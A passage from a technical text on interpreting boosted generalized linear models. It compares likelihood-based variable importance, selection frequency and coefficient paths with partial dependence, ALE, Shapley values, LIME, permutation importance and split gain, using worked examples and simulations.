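| 4 | A | 252.47 | 1.56 | 8.4% |
| 5 | A | 251.55 | 0.92 | 5.0% |
| 6 | B | 250.66 | 0.89 | 4.8% |

A's credits add up to 17.66 and B's single credit is 0.89, so A's importance is 95% and B's is 5%. A was selected in five of the six steps, so its selection frequency is only 83%.

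The two figures differ because selection frequency counts all steps equally, while repeated updates of the same predictor reduce the loss by less and less. With squared error and a step length of 0.1, for example, each update removes a tenth of the remaining slope. The reduction in loss is proportional to the square of that slope, so the next update of the predictor reduces the loss by 81% as much as the last. Ten updates in a row give 88% of the reduction the predictor can achieve alone. Boosting may well select it thirty more times, with very little further reduction.

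The gap between selection frequency and importance can be far wider than in the worked example. Obster and Heumann (2024), in *Sparse-Group Boosting with Balanced Selection Frequencies*, simulated 100 observations of 200 predictors and let boosting choose between single predictors and groups of five. The predictor with the largest true coefficient was selected in only 4 of the 204 steps, about 2%, but had an importance of 29%. They used a step length of 1, so a few updates could have a large effect. A group of five other predictors was selected in 25% of the steps and had an importance of 23%. When a group is selected, the whole group gets the credit, and Obster and Heumann point out that there is no way to tell how much is due to each member. Coefficients don't have this problem because they can be added.

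The importance percentages are shares of the model's total gain, which may be small. In the worked example, the total gain is 18.5 out of 269.2, or 7%, and A accounts for 95% of that gain. Importance also depends on how common a predictor is. For a yes/no predictor, G is the squared gap in outcome rates multiplied by n × q × (1 − q), where q is the proportion of people with a "yes". If 1% of people have a condition instead of half of them, the same gap in outcome rates gives a first credit about 25 times smaller. A rare condition that greatly raises a patient's risk can therefore rank near the bottom.

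### The selection record and coefficient paths

The selection record for the worked example is A, A, A, A, A, B. It shows when each predictor entered the model, which the final coefficients and importance percentages do not. A coefficient path plots the same history, with the step number on the horizontal axis and one line for each coefficient. The paths come with the fitted model in mboost because the software stores every update. Hofner and colleagues show that a user can move a model back from 100 steps to 10 and forward again to 40 without refitting.

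For the body-fat data, Bühlmann and Hothorn printed the coefficients of the linear model at 45 steps, close to the best stopping point, and at 100.

| Predictor | Coefficient after 45 steps | Coefficient after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0023 | 0.0136 |
| Waist circumference | 0.1893 | 0.1897 |
| Hip circumference | 0.3489 | 0.3516 |
| Elbow breadth | 0 | −0.3841 |
| Knee breadth | 1.5218 | 1.7366 |
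| Skinfold composite | 3.3269 | 3.3269 |
| Second composite of three measurements | 3.6052 | 3.6565 |
| Third composite of three measurements | 0.5043 | 0.5954 |
| Composite of four measurements | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient of the skinfold composite is the same to the last printed digit, so boosting didn't update it in the 55 later steps. The waist and hip coefficients changed by less than 1%. The later steps mostly made small corrections to other coefficients. The coefficient for knee breadth rose by 14%, the one for age rose nearly sixfold from almost nothing, and elbow breadth entered the model.

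A reader who saw only the 100-step model could most easily misjudge elbow breadth. Its coefficient is negative and larger in magnitude than that of hip circumference, which invites an explanation, but resampling suggested stopping before elbow breadth entered the model. The composite of four measurements never entered, probably more because it overlaps with the other three composites than because it is unrelated to body fat.

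The importance percentages also depend on the stopping iteration. In the worked example, A has 100% after five steps and 95% after six. With hundreds more steps, the model would approach the full maximum-likelihood fit, whose total gain is 21.4, and B's share would rise to about 10%. Reports of importance should therefore include the stopping iteration. Early stopping tends to make the strongest predictors look relatively stronger, much as it does with coefficients.

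#### Straight and curved parts

If the linear part of an effect and the deviation from it are separate base-learners, each has its own importance. The mboost plot stacks the two in a single bar, so the reader can see how much of a predictor's importance came from the deviation. The plot shows interactions in separate bars because there is no obvious way to split their importance between the variables involved.

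In *Automatic Componentwise Boosting*, Coors and colleagues tallied loss reductions in the same way for a model that predicts from census data whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The model included both a linear and a curved part for age, but only a linear part for education. Marital status reduced the loss twice as much as education. Their system first fits one function per predictor, then interactions between pairs, and finally deep trees. These stages accounted for 53.6%, 28.6% and 17.9% of the total reduction in the loss. This suggests that a good part of what the system learned was readable, but the shares depend on the order of the stages, since the trees could only reduce the loss that remained after the simpler stages.

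### Gains on the training data

Importance credits are calculated on the same data used for fitting, where the loss keeps falling long after predictions for new cases have stopped improving. In the curved model that Hofner and colleagues fitted to the body-fat data, the sum of squared errors over the 71 women fell from 483 after about 47 steps to 407 after 100, or 5.7 per woman. On women left out of the fitting, the average squared error was lowest at step 30 and was 18.5 by step 100. On the whole, the steps after 30 did not improve prediction, but `varimp` would still count each of them towards some variable's importance.

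Cross-validating the stopping iteration removes much of this problem, but not all of it, because even the early steps fit some noise. An analyst can also apply the same formula to the loss on held-out data, so that an update that makes predictions worse gets a negative credit. The credits still add up to the total change, for the same reason as before. The R package compboost tracks both losses. In its example, which predicts the fuel economy of cars, the training loss fell from 3.0 at step 100 to 2.2 at step 500, while the loss on held-out cars rose from 2.8 to 3.1. The best step was the 98th. With only a fifth of a small dataset held out, these credits would be very noisy.

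### Importance is not significance

If every person in the worked example appeared ten times, the slopes would be the same, since they are ratios, and boosting would make the same six updates. Each fall would be ten times as large. The percentages wouldn't change, even though the evidence that B matters would be far stronger.

The usual test for adding B to a logistic regression that already contains A uses twice the fall in negative log-likelihood between the two fully fitted models. With 400 people, this statistic is 4.6 (p = 0.03). With the same rates, it is 2.3 (p = 0.13) for 200 people and 46 (with a tiny p-value) for 4,000. B's importance in the six-step model is 5% in all three cases.

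Running that test on the predictors boosting selected doesn't solve the problem either. The test assumes that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data, but boosting picked those predictors because they fitted the data well. In a thesis on model selection, Ruegamer calls classical inference after selection invalid and derives corrected methods, including one for models selected by boosting with squared error.

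Strömer and colleagues describe a cruder check called probing, which uses the selection record. The analyst adds a randomly shuffled copy of each predictor to the data and stops boosting as soon as a copy is selected. Shuffling destroys any link with the outcome, so once a copy is selected, real predictors with equally weak links can no longer be distinguished from noise.

Strömer and colleagues use importance to make models smaller. Their method drops every base-learner that accounts for less than a chosen share of the total fall in loss, such as 1%, and boosts again with the rest. In one simulated dataset, where cross-validation chose 1,004 steps, the model had selected 23 of 50 predictors although only six had any effect. The 1% rule kept those six and removed the other 17. Four of the six had most of the importance. The other two each had less than 10%, although their true coefficients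 were at least two-thirds as large as those of the first four. These two predictors were strongly correlated and their coefficients had opposite signs, so their effects probably cancelled out in most of the data. Unlike stopping earlier, the method doesn't shrink the remaining coefficients further. But the 1% threshold is a convention, and a weak but real predictor can fall below it.

### Near-identical predictors

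When two predictors carry almost the same information, boosting can give one of them all the credit. For example, two standardised predictors might have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with a continuous outcome. Boosting selects the first because it fits slightly better. Each update then lowers the outcome's remaining correlation with the second predictor almost as much as with the first, so boosting keeps selecting the first until little is left to explain.

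With a step length of 0.1, boosting selects the first predictor in each of the first 51 steps. By then its coefficient is 0.498, compared with 0.5 if it were the only predictor in the model. Boosting first selects the second predictor at step 52 and gives it a small negative coefficient. Any model stopped before step 52 therefore gives the two predictors importances of 100% and 0%, although the first alone would explain 25% of the variance and the second alone 24%. In a new sample, the second predictor could easily have the higher correlation with the response, and the importances would then be reversed.

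Less strongly correlated predictors tend to split the credit instead. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.8 and fit the outcome equally well, boosting alternates between them and each ends up with half. A single underlying cause measured in two ways can then rank below a weaker cause measured once. Because credits add up, an analyst can avoid both problems by reporting one total for a set of related measurements, such as all four composites in the body-fat data. The total is much more stable than its parts. Simulations in which the true predictors are known give a better idea of how often boosting picks the wrong member of such a pair.

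### Why base-learners need equal degrees of freedom

The competition at each step is fair only if the base-learners are equally flexible. Hofner, Hothorn and colleagues (2009) proved this in *A Framework for Unbiased Model Selection Based on Boosting* for two categorical predictors unrelated to the outcome. If the predictors have M₁ and M₂ categories and the noise has variance σ², the second predictor's residual sum of squares at the first step is lower than the first's by σ²(M₂ − M₁) on average. An uninformative predictor with ten categories therefore beats an uninformative yes/no predictor by 8σ² on average, because each extra category gives the base-learner another coefficient to fit to noise.

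This effect is large on the scale of the worked example. Standard likelihood theory implies that a fully fitted ten-category predictor unrelated to the outcome lowers the negative log-likelihood by about 4.5 on average. B, which has a real effect, lowers it by only 2.3 when added to a model that already contains A.

Boosting also favours smooth base-learners over linear ones. A smooth base-learner can fit a straight line as a special case, so it never fits worse than a linear base-learner for the same predictor. In simulations by Hofner and colleagues where the true effect was a straight line and both base-learners were available, boosting never selected the linear one.

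Their remedy is to penalise the flexible base-learners until all have the same degrees of freedom. Here, degrees of freedom measure how much noise a base-learner fits on average, in units of σ². A straight line has one degree of freedom. If S is the matrix that turns the negative gradient into a base-learner's fitted values, the degrees of freedom are the trace of 2S − SᵀS. Hofner and colleagues proved that two useless predictors have the same expected residual sum of squares exactly when their degrees of freedom are equal. A smooth curve with the usual penalty can't go below two, because the penalty doesn't shrink its straight-line part, so the analyst has to split off the line and give the remaining deviation one degree of freedom.

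The penalty can be severe. In an idealised case where a ten-category predictor is coded as nine orthogonal columns of equal norm, allowing one degree of freedom shrinks each update to about 6% of the ordinary least-squares fit. The penalty shrinks real effects along with noise, and Hofner and colleagues found that it worsened the estimates for a categorical predictor with a genuine effect. Selecting the predictor repeatedly can make up the difference, but this takes more iterations, and stopping early will leave some of the shrinkage in place.

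Hofner and colleagues modelled whether beech trees in northern Bavaria had lost more than a quarter of their leaves, using 1,793 observations from 83 plots. Here too, the model with equal degrees of freedom predicted better than the uncorrected one, in eight of ten cross-validation rounds. It used a straight line for the trees' age and a line plus a curve for canopy density. That difference wouldn't have meant much if the selection had favoured curves.

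Base-learners with equal degrees of freedom fit the same amount of noise on average, but boosting doesn't select them equally often. A single column fits very little noise most of the time and a lot occasionally, while nine penalised columns fit a moderate amount nearly every time. In the idealised case, boosting on pure noise would choose the nine columns over a single column about two times out of three. Obster and Heumann likewise report that larger groups can keep an advantage. They propose a correction that simulates random outcomes, counts how often each group is selected in the first step, and adjusts the degrees of freedom until the counts even out.

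glmboost still has this issue, even though it treats the columns of a categorical predictor separately and each column has one degree of freedom. A ten-category predictor has nine chances to be selected at every step, while age has one. Adding up the nine columns' credits to get an importance for the whole predictor also adds up any noise they fitted.

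## What post-hoc methods compute, and when they match a direct reading

A boosted tree model has no coefficients to read. Lampa, Lind and colleagues (2014), in *The identification of complex interactions in epidemiology and toxicology*, turn instead to measures of variable importance and to partial dependence plots. Most post-hoc methods need nothing from a model except its predictions: the analyst changes the inputs, records the new predictions and summarises the differences. The same methods therefore work on a boosted GLM, where the coefficients already give the right answer. The six-step model of the 400-person data makes a convenient test. Its log-odds are

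f(A, B) = −0.405 + 0.937 × (A − 0.5) + 0.100 × (B − 0.5)

where A and B are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A method that describes this model fully should return 0.937 and 0.100 in some form.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Analysts use a partial dependence plot to see how the average prediction changes with one predictor. To find its height at the value x, they give everyone in the data that value of predictor j, leave the other predictors alone, and average the predictions:

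PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) × the sum over all people i of f(x, person i's other predictors)

If the model is additive, each person's prediction is fⱼ(x) plus whatever the other predictors contribute for that person. Averaging leaves fⱼ(x) as it is and turns the other contributions into a constant, so

PDⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) + constant

In the six-step model, the plot for A has a height of −0.874 at "no" and 0.063 at "yes", and the difference, 0.937, is the coefficient. The derivation does not depend on how the model was fitted. Boosted stumps also give an additive model, so their partial dependence plots on the log-odds scale are exactly their partial effects.

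A partial dependence plot is an average, so it can hide differences between people. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed plotting the curves behind that average, one per person, called individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. In an additive model, all the ICE curves for a predictor have the same shape and differ only in height. Curves that cross or fan out indicate an interaction, which the average alone cannot reveal.

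Partial dependence can also require predictions for rare combinations of predictor values, such as a man's height of two metres and weight of 45 kilograms. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this. The calculation has four steps.

1. Divide the range of predictor j into intervals with ends z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, usually with about the same number of people in each.
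2. For each person in an interval, predict at both ends of that interval, keeping the person's other predictors, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval, and add the averages from the left up to x.
4. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

In an additive model, every difference in interval k equals fⱼ(zₖ) − fⱼ(zₖ₋₁), because the other terms cancel. Summing these differences up to x gives fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(z₀). After centring, the accumulated local effects curve is therefore the partial effect fⱼ minus its mean.

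A simpler way to avoid impossible people would be to average the predictions for people whose x₁ is close to a given value, which Apley and Zhu call an M plot. For the model x₁ + x₂², the M plot of x₁ shows x₁ plus the average of x₂² among people with that x₁, so the curve mixes the two effects if the predictors are correlated. Subtracting two predictions for the same person that differ only in x₁ removes x₂².

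ALE also takes less computation, because it needs only two predictions per person however fine the grid, while partial dependence needs one per person for every grid point. Apley and Zhu modelled 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals and plotted pairs of predictors on a grid with 100 intervals each way. Each partial dependence plot took about eight minutes, and each ALE plot took less than a second.

Even when the model is additive, Apley and Zhu warn against reading either curve as what would happen to one person if their predictor moved across its whole range. When predictors are correlated, most of that movement would take the person outside the data. The same warning applies to a coefficient in a boosted GLM, although the phrase "holding the other predictors fixed" makes it easy to forget.

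### Shapley values

Analysts use Shapley values to find out how much each predictor contributed to one person's prediction. Imagine revealing the person's predictor values one at a time, in random order. The starting point is the average prediction, each new value moves the expected prediction, and the predictor gets the credit for that move. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

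φⱼ = the average over orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of predictors that came before j, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the values in S are known.

There are two common ways to compute v(S), and they give different Shapley values. The marginal version sets the predictors in S to the person's values for everyone in the data, leaves the other predictors as they are, and averages the predictions. For a single predictor, this is the partial dependence plot at the person's value. The conditional version averages the predictions only over people who share the person's values in S, which for a single predictor gives the M plot.

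For an additive model, the marginal v(S) is the intercept, plus fₖ(xₖ) for each predictor in S, plus the mean of fₖ for each predictor outside it. Revealing predictor j replaces the mean of fⱼ by fⱼ(xⱼ), whichever predictors came before. Every order gives the same credit, so

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − the mean of fⱼ

In a boosted GLM, the Shapley value of xⱼ is βⱼ times the distance of xⱼ from its mean. In the six-step model, someone with both A and B gets 0.469 for A and 0.050 for B. Adding these to the average log-odds of −0.405 gives 0.114, or a probability of 52.8%. A person of average age would get a Shapley value of zero for age however large the age coefficient, so a small value doesn't mean that the predictor has little effect in the model.

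Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this result for marginal Shapley values, however strongly the predictors depend on one another. They also trained an additive model on US census data about travel to work and ran KernelSHAP, a standard program that estimates these values by regression. For the predictor they plotted, the estimates fell almost exactly on the model's own curve, including its jumps.

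Estimates of Shapley values can be less exact when only part of a model is additive. *Shapley Values* (2025) considers models in which some predictors contribute separately while the rest interact. An estimator that samples random orders of the predictors, each together with its reverse, recovers the separate predictors' values exactly, but the version of KernelSHAP that samples sets of predictors in pairs does not.

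#### Conditional Shapley values

The conditional version matches the partial effects of an additive model when the predictors are independent, but Bordt and von Luxburg show that it may not when the predictors are dependent. The near-identical predictors from the discussion of importance are an example. Their correlation is 0.99, and after 51 steps boosting has given the first a coefficient of 0.498 and the second zero. Suppose someone is one standard deviation above average on both, and the average of each predictor changes linearly with the other.

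If the second predictor is added first, the expected value of the first predictor given the second is about 0.99, so the expected prediction rises by 0.498 × 0.99 = 0.493. If the second predictor is added last, the prediction doesn't change. Its average credit is therefore 0.247, and the first predictor gets the remaining 0.251. The marginal Shapley values are 0.498 for the first predictor and 0 for the second, as in the equation.

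So the conditional version gives nearly half the credit to a predictor that the model doesn't contain. This misleads someone who wants to know what the model does, for instance to check whether it uses a forbidden variable. It is more reasonable for someone who wants to know which measurements are informative, since the second predictor would have predicted almost as well. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that importance measures built on marginal and conditional distributions often differ drastically when predictors are highly correlated.

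Software doesn't always make the choice of v(S) obvious. According to Leblanc, TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for trees, uses a different v(S) from the original proposal, so a predictor with no influence on the model can get a nonzero value.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Analysts use it to find a simple model that behaves like the complicated one near a particular case. LIME makes altered copies z of the case x, for example by deleting random words from a document, and obtains the model's prediction f(z) for each. It then chooses a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few predictors, that minimises

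the sum over copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) falls with the distance D between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly it falls. The term Ω(g) penalises the complexity of g, for instance by allowing at most ten words.

If f is the log-odds of a boosted GLM and LIME's linear model g may use every predictor, g can match f exactly at every perturbed copy of the case, so LIME returns the GLM's coefficients whatever the weights. If the model is additive but curved, LIME returns roughly the slope of each curve near the case, and that slope depends on the kernel width σ. Marginal Shapley values have no kernel width. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that, contrary to a common belief, these values depend on the person's own predictor values and not on the neighbourhood around that person.

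In the best-known example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, so it had no word weights to inspect. A boosted GLM on the same words would probably have selected "Posting" early, and its coefficient would have been visible without LIME.

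### Log-odds and probabilities

All these matches hold on the log-odds scale. Probabilities aren't additive in the predictors, so a post-hoc method applied to probabilities gives results for each predictor that depend on the others.

An invented model with two independent yes/no predictors, each equally often 0 and 1, makes the difference plain. Its log-odds are −5 + 3a + 3b, which gives these probabilities:

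| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0.7% | 11.9% |
| a = 1 | 11.9% | 73.1% |

On the log-odds scale, everyone with a = 1 gets a marginal Shapley value of 1.5 for a. On the probability scale, the value is 24 percentage points for someone who also has b = 1 and 12 points for someone who doesn't. The partial dependence plot rises about 36 points, from 6% to 43%, but this averages an 11-point rise for people without b and a 61-point rise for people with it. The ICE curves are parallel in log-odds but far from parallel in probabilities, so an analyst who plotted only probabilities might wrongly conclude that the model contains an interaction term.

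LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, works on probabilities. Close to a given person, its weight for a predictor is about β × p × (1 − p), the slope of the S-shaped probability curve, where β is the predictor's coefficient and p is the person's predicted probability. Ranking people by their LIME weight for age would therefore mostly reflect how close their predictions were to 50%.

Readers often want probabilities, so these figures aren't mistakes. But anyone comparing a post-hoc summary with coefficients must first compute it on the log-odds scale. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) makes the equivalent choice for survival data by computing ALE curves on the linear predictor of a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event. The height of each curve is therefore a contribution to the log relative hazard.

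### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's predictions depend on a predictor. The analyst shuffles the predictor's values among the people, which breaks its link with the outcome, and records the rise in loss:

Iⱼ = the loss after shuffling predictor j − the loss before

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss.

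In the six-step model, we can calculate the average rise in total loss over all shuffles by hand. Each person's loss is log(1 + eᶠ) − yf. A and B are balanced and unrelated in these data, so shuffling A leaves the total of log(1 + eᶠ) unchanged on average. Before shuffling, A contributes 0.937 × 30 = 28.1 to the total of yf, where 30 is half the gap between the 110 outcomes among people with A and the 50 among people without. After shuffling, this contribution averages zero, so the loss rises by 28.1 on average. The same calculation for B gives 0.100 × 10 = 1.0.

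Likelihood-based importance gave 17.7 for A and 0.9 for B. The permutation figures add up to 29.1, although the whole model improves on the constant model by only 18.5. They can exceed the total because shuffling a predictor, unlike removing it, gives many people the wrong value. This leads to confident errors that a model without the predictor would not make.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derive the size of this effect for squared error. If the true relationship is additive and the model has learned it, the permutation importance of predictor j is twice the variance of fⱼ. If fⱼ is a straight line with slope β, this equals 2β² times the variance of the predictor. When the predictors are unrelated, fully fitted boosting assigns each one an importance equal to the variance of fⱼ, so permutation importance is twice as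 large but gives the same percentages.

Boosted models that stop early don't satisfy that condition. The formula in Fisher and colleagues for a linear model with squared error can be rearranged as

Iⱼ = 2βⱼ × (βⱼ × the variance of xⱼ + the covariance of xⱼ with the residual)

Early stopping usually leaves some of the predictor's signal in the residual, so the covariance isn't zero. Permutation importance is then larger than the coefficient alone would imply. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) describes a related case, in which a predictor has a coefficient of 0.5 in several linear models but its permutation importance differs between them.

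#### When the rankings disagree

With correlated predictors, permutation importance and likelihood-based importance can put predictors in a different order. Suppose that two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and of 0.5 with a continuous outcome of variance 1. A third predictor is unrelated to them and has a correlation of 0.35 with the outcome. Fully fitted boosting in small steps gives these values, measured in units of squared error per person:

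| | Coefficient | Permutation importance | Likelihood-based importance | Loss of fit when refitting without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the correlated pair | 0.278 | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.028 |
| Unrelated predictor | 0.350 | 0.245 | 0.123 | 0.123 |

Permutation importance ranks the unrelated predictor first, whereas likelihood-based importance ranks it last. Correlation lowers the coefficients of the pair because the two predictors split the effect they have in common, and permutation importance depends on the squared coefficient. Likelihood-based importance counts the fall in loss at each boosting update, including the early updates, when either member of the pair could explain that common effect.

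The last column shows the loss from dropping the predictor and refitting the model, which is small for either member of the pair. Leblanc reports that permutation importance and this leave-one-out measure have disagreed even for a small linear model. Software error needn't be the cause, since the two measures also disagree in the table, where the model is linear and every number is exact. *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables* (2019) adds that permutation importance is a multiple of the F statistic, the usual test of a coefficient in linear regression, only if the predictor is uncorrelated with the others.

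Each column measures a different kind of importance, and none is the true one. Permutation importance estimates how much worse a finished model would predict if a measurement became unreliable. The refitting column helps decide whether to collect the measurement at all. Likelihood-based importance describes how the model came to fit as well as it does. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) finds that permutation importance is accurate for linear models however correlated the predictors are, but can be very misleading for random forests and neural networks.

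### Split gain in boosted trees

Boosted trees have a counterpart to likelihood-based importance. Each split reduces the squared error with which a tree fits the negative gradient. If a split sends n₁ people left and n₂ people right, and the average gradients in the two groups are g₁ and g₂, the reduction is

gain = n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × (g₁ − g₂)²

The split-gain importance of a predictor is the sum of the gains from all the splits that use it, across every tree. Analysts use it to see which predictors reduced the loss most during training.

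For a yes/no predictor and trees with a single split, the gain is the quantity that component-wise boosting maximises when it chooses a base-learner. Applying the formula to the six updates of the worked example gives 20.0 for A and 1.0 for B, or 95% and 5% of the total. Likelihood-based importance gave the same percentages.

The match no longer holds with deeper trees. A lower split applies only to the people who reached it, and its gain may depend on the split above it, yet the measure assigns the whole gain to the predictor used in the lower split. Lampa and colleagues note that the measure combines separate effects and interactions, so a high value doesn't show whether a predictor has a separate effect or an interaction.

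### A signal that exists only in a product

In this example, 400 people are divided equally among the four combinations of two predictors, a and b, each coded −1 or +1. The outcome occurs in 80% of people whose values match and 20% of people whose values differ. The log-odds are 1.386 × a × b, where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2. Neither predictor is useful alone, because the outcome rate is 50% at both values of a and both values of b. Together, they can be used to predict the outcome correctly for 80% of people.

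Suppose a tree model has learned the four rates exactly. On the log-odds scale, its partial dependence at a = 1 is the average of 1.386 × b over everyone, which is zero because half of the people have b = 1 and half have b = −1. The average at a = −1 is also zero, so the curve for a is flat, and by the same argument so is the curve for b. The curves are also flat on the probability scale, because 80% and 20% average to 50% at both ends. ALE curves are flat too, because changing a from −1 to 1 raises the log-odds by 2.77 for half of the people and lowers them by 2.77 for the rest.

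A boosted GLM without an interaction term does no better. It starts by predicting 50% for everyone. The negative gradients of the people with a = 1 add up to zero, as do those of the people with a = −1, so the best line for a has a slope of zero, and the same is true for b. No update can improve the fit, so the model still predicts 50% for everyone after any number of steps. In a real sample the groups wouldn't balance perfectly, and boosting would fit small coefficients to the chance differences.

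| Calculation | Result for a | Result for b |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and ALE for the tree model | Flat | Flat |
| Permutation importance for the tree model (rise in total loss) | 166 | 166 |
| Split gain in a first tree that splits on a, then on b | 0 | 36 |
| Marginal Shapley values, person with a = 1, b = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Marginal Shapley values, person with a = 1, b = −1 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
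| Coefficients in the boosted GLM without a product term | 0 | 0 |

Permutation importance shows that the tree model depends on both predictors, but not that it depends on them jointly. Split gain assigns all the importance to whichever predictor the tree splits on second, because the first split does not reduce the loss by itself.

*PDD-SHAP* (2022) proves that when a model is written as a sum of terms, Shapley values divide each term equally among the predictors that appear in it. Each predictor in a product of two therefore receives half, here 0.69. For a person with a = 1 and b = 1, an additive model with coefficients of 0.69 and no product gives the same prediction and the same Shapley values. For a person with a = 1 and b = −1, the additive model predicts 50% and the product model 20%. As Bordt and von Luxburg observe, nobody can tell from one person's Shapley values whether a model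 contains separate effects or interactions.

LIME's result depends on the width of its neighbourhood. Suppose that it samples the four combinations of a and b equally often, and multiplies a sample's weight by w for each predictor that differs from the person's own. For someone with a = 1 and b = 1, LIME's slope on the probability scale is then 0.3 × (1 − w) / (1 + w) for each predictor, which is 0.25 if w is 0.1 and 0.02 if w is 0.9. As the neighbourhood widens, w approaches 1 and the slope approaches zero, so LIME misses the signal, as partial dependence does.

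#### How exact must the cancellation be?

Perfect balance is a special case. Apley and Zhu point out that for a product of functions, partial dependence recovers one function multiplied by the average of the other. If 70% of people had b = 1, the average of b would be 0.4, and the curve for a would have a slope of 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.55. The true slope is 1.386 for those people and −1.386 for the rest. The boosted GLM would now also select a, with a coefficient approaching 0.49. The curve for b and its coefficient would still be zero.

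Correlation between the predictors affects partial dependence and ALE curves differently. For the model x₁ × x₂, with normally distributed predictors whose correlation is ρ, Apley and Zhu calculate that the partial dependence curves are flat whatever ρ is, while the ALE curve for x₁ is the parabola ½ρ(x₁² − 1). They argue that neither curve is clearly more meaningful, because no one should interpret single-predictor curves alone when the predictors interact strongly.

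Goldstein and colleagues show the cancellation in a fitted model. They fitted boosted trees to 1,000 simulated cases in which the outcome falls as x₂ increases if x₃ is negative and rises equally steeply if x₃ is positive. The partial dependence plot for x₂ was nearly flat, while the ICE curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling. They found a milder version in Boston house-price data. A random forest's partial dependence plot for the age of the homes was largely flat, but in the ICE curves predicted prices rose with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few.

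A summary designed for interactions also detects the product. The H statistic, which Lampa and colleagues use to search for interactions between pollutants, compares the partial dependence of two predictors together with the sum of their separate curves. Its square is

H² = the sum of (PDₐᵦ − PDₐ − PDᵦ)² / the sum of PDₐᵦ²

where each PD has an average of zero. In an additive model H is 0. In the product example the separate curves are zero, so H is 1, its maximum. The analyst does have to compute it for each pair, though, and estimates from real samples are rarely exactly zero.

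A boosted GLM can fit this interaction if the analyst adds the product a × b as another base-learner. Boosting then selects the product at every step, its coefficient approaches 1.386, and its importance is 100%. At that coefficient, the odds ratio for a is 16 among people with b = 1 and 1/16 among people with b = −1. But the analyst has to supply the product, and there are 45 possible pairs with 10 predictors and 4,950 with 100. Su and Bai (2020), in *Stochastic gradient boosting frequency-severity model of insurance claims*, argue for tree boosting because it can find interactions without a list of candidates.

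The flat curve looks like the zero coefficient, but it incompletely describes a model that predicts well, so checking the predictions gives no warning. The zero coefficient correctly describes a model that has learned nothing, and the analyst can discover the problem by checking that model's predictions, which are no better than a coin toss.

### Rebuilding the model from its description

A direct reading of a boosted GLM is complete, because anyone with the intercept and the coefficients can calculate every prediction. Partial dependence plots also allow this if the model is additive on the scale of the plots. The analyst adds the height of each centred curve at the person's values to the average log-odds, and the sum is the model's predicted log-odds. The model in the product example is not additive, so this procedure gives 50% for everyone, while the model predicts 20% or 80%.

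An analyst can run this check on any black box by comparing the rebuilt predictions with the black box's own. If the two nearly agree, the curves could replace the black box, as Rudin argues of any perfect explanation. Otherwise, the difference measures how much the curves leave out.

Bordt and von Luxburg explain that any model of d predictors is a sum of terms for single predictors, pairs, triples and so on, and that a complete explanation must include all 2ᵈ of them, counting the constant. With ten predictors that is 1,024 terms, whereas Shapley values give ten numbers per person. Bordt and von Luxburg define extended Shapley values that give groups of predictors their own terms. The version with pairs recovers any model that has no interactions beyond pairs, such as an EBM with functions of two predictors. With ten predictors it has 56 terms, which is a lot to read but possible. A random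 forest they trained to predict income relied on interactions among many more than two predictors.

Complicated interactions don't always improve predictions. In one set of comparisons, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar cases in the data, had a high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than an additive model. A post-hoc summary of a classifier like this loses a lot of information about the model, but not necessarily much about the outcome.

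Chang adds that the statistical properties of post-hoc summaries are generally less well understood than those of the fitted model, whereas a smooth additive model comes with confidence bands for its curves. Boosted GLMs don't have this advantage because they lack standard errors.

A complete description can also be too long to use. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone could understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of predictors contribute, even if they could see every weight. The analyst of a large boosted GLM therefore has to summarise as well, for example by adding up the contributions of related predictors, but each total is an exact part of the log-odds, and the reader can still look up the coefficients behind it.

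## Simulations of selection and estimation in boosted models

In a simulation, researchers choose the equation that generates the outcome, so they know which predictors matter and can count a method's mistakes. When cross-validation chooses the stopping iteration, boosting usually finds the strong predictors but also selects many useless ones. One design by Strömer and colleagues had 500 cases and 1,000 candidate predictors, three of which affected the average outcome, and boosting selected about 100 useless ones as well.

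### Why good predictions allow useless predictors

A useless predictor with a tiny coefficient does little harm to predictions. Suppose there are 500 cases, the predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the noise in the outcome also has variance 1. A fully fitted useless predictor then adds 1/500 = 0.002 to the average squared error on new cases. Estimating a real coefficient of 2 as 5% too small adds 0.1² = 0.01, as much as five useless predictors. Predictions therefore improve if boosting continues until the real coefficients are close to their full size, and useless predictors enter in the meantime.

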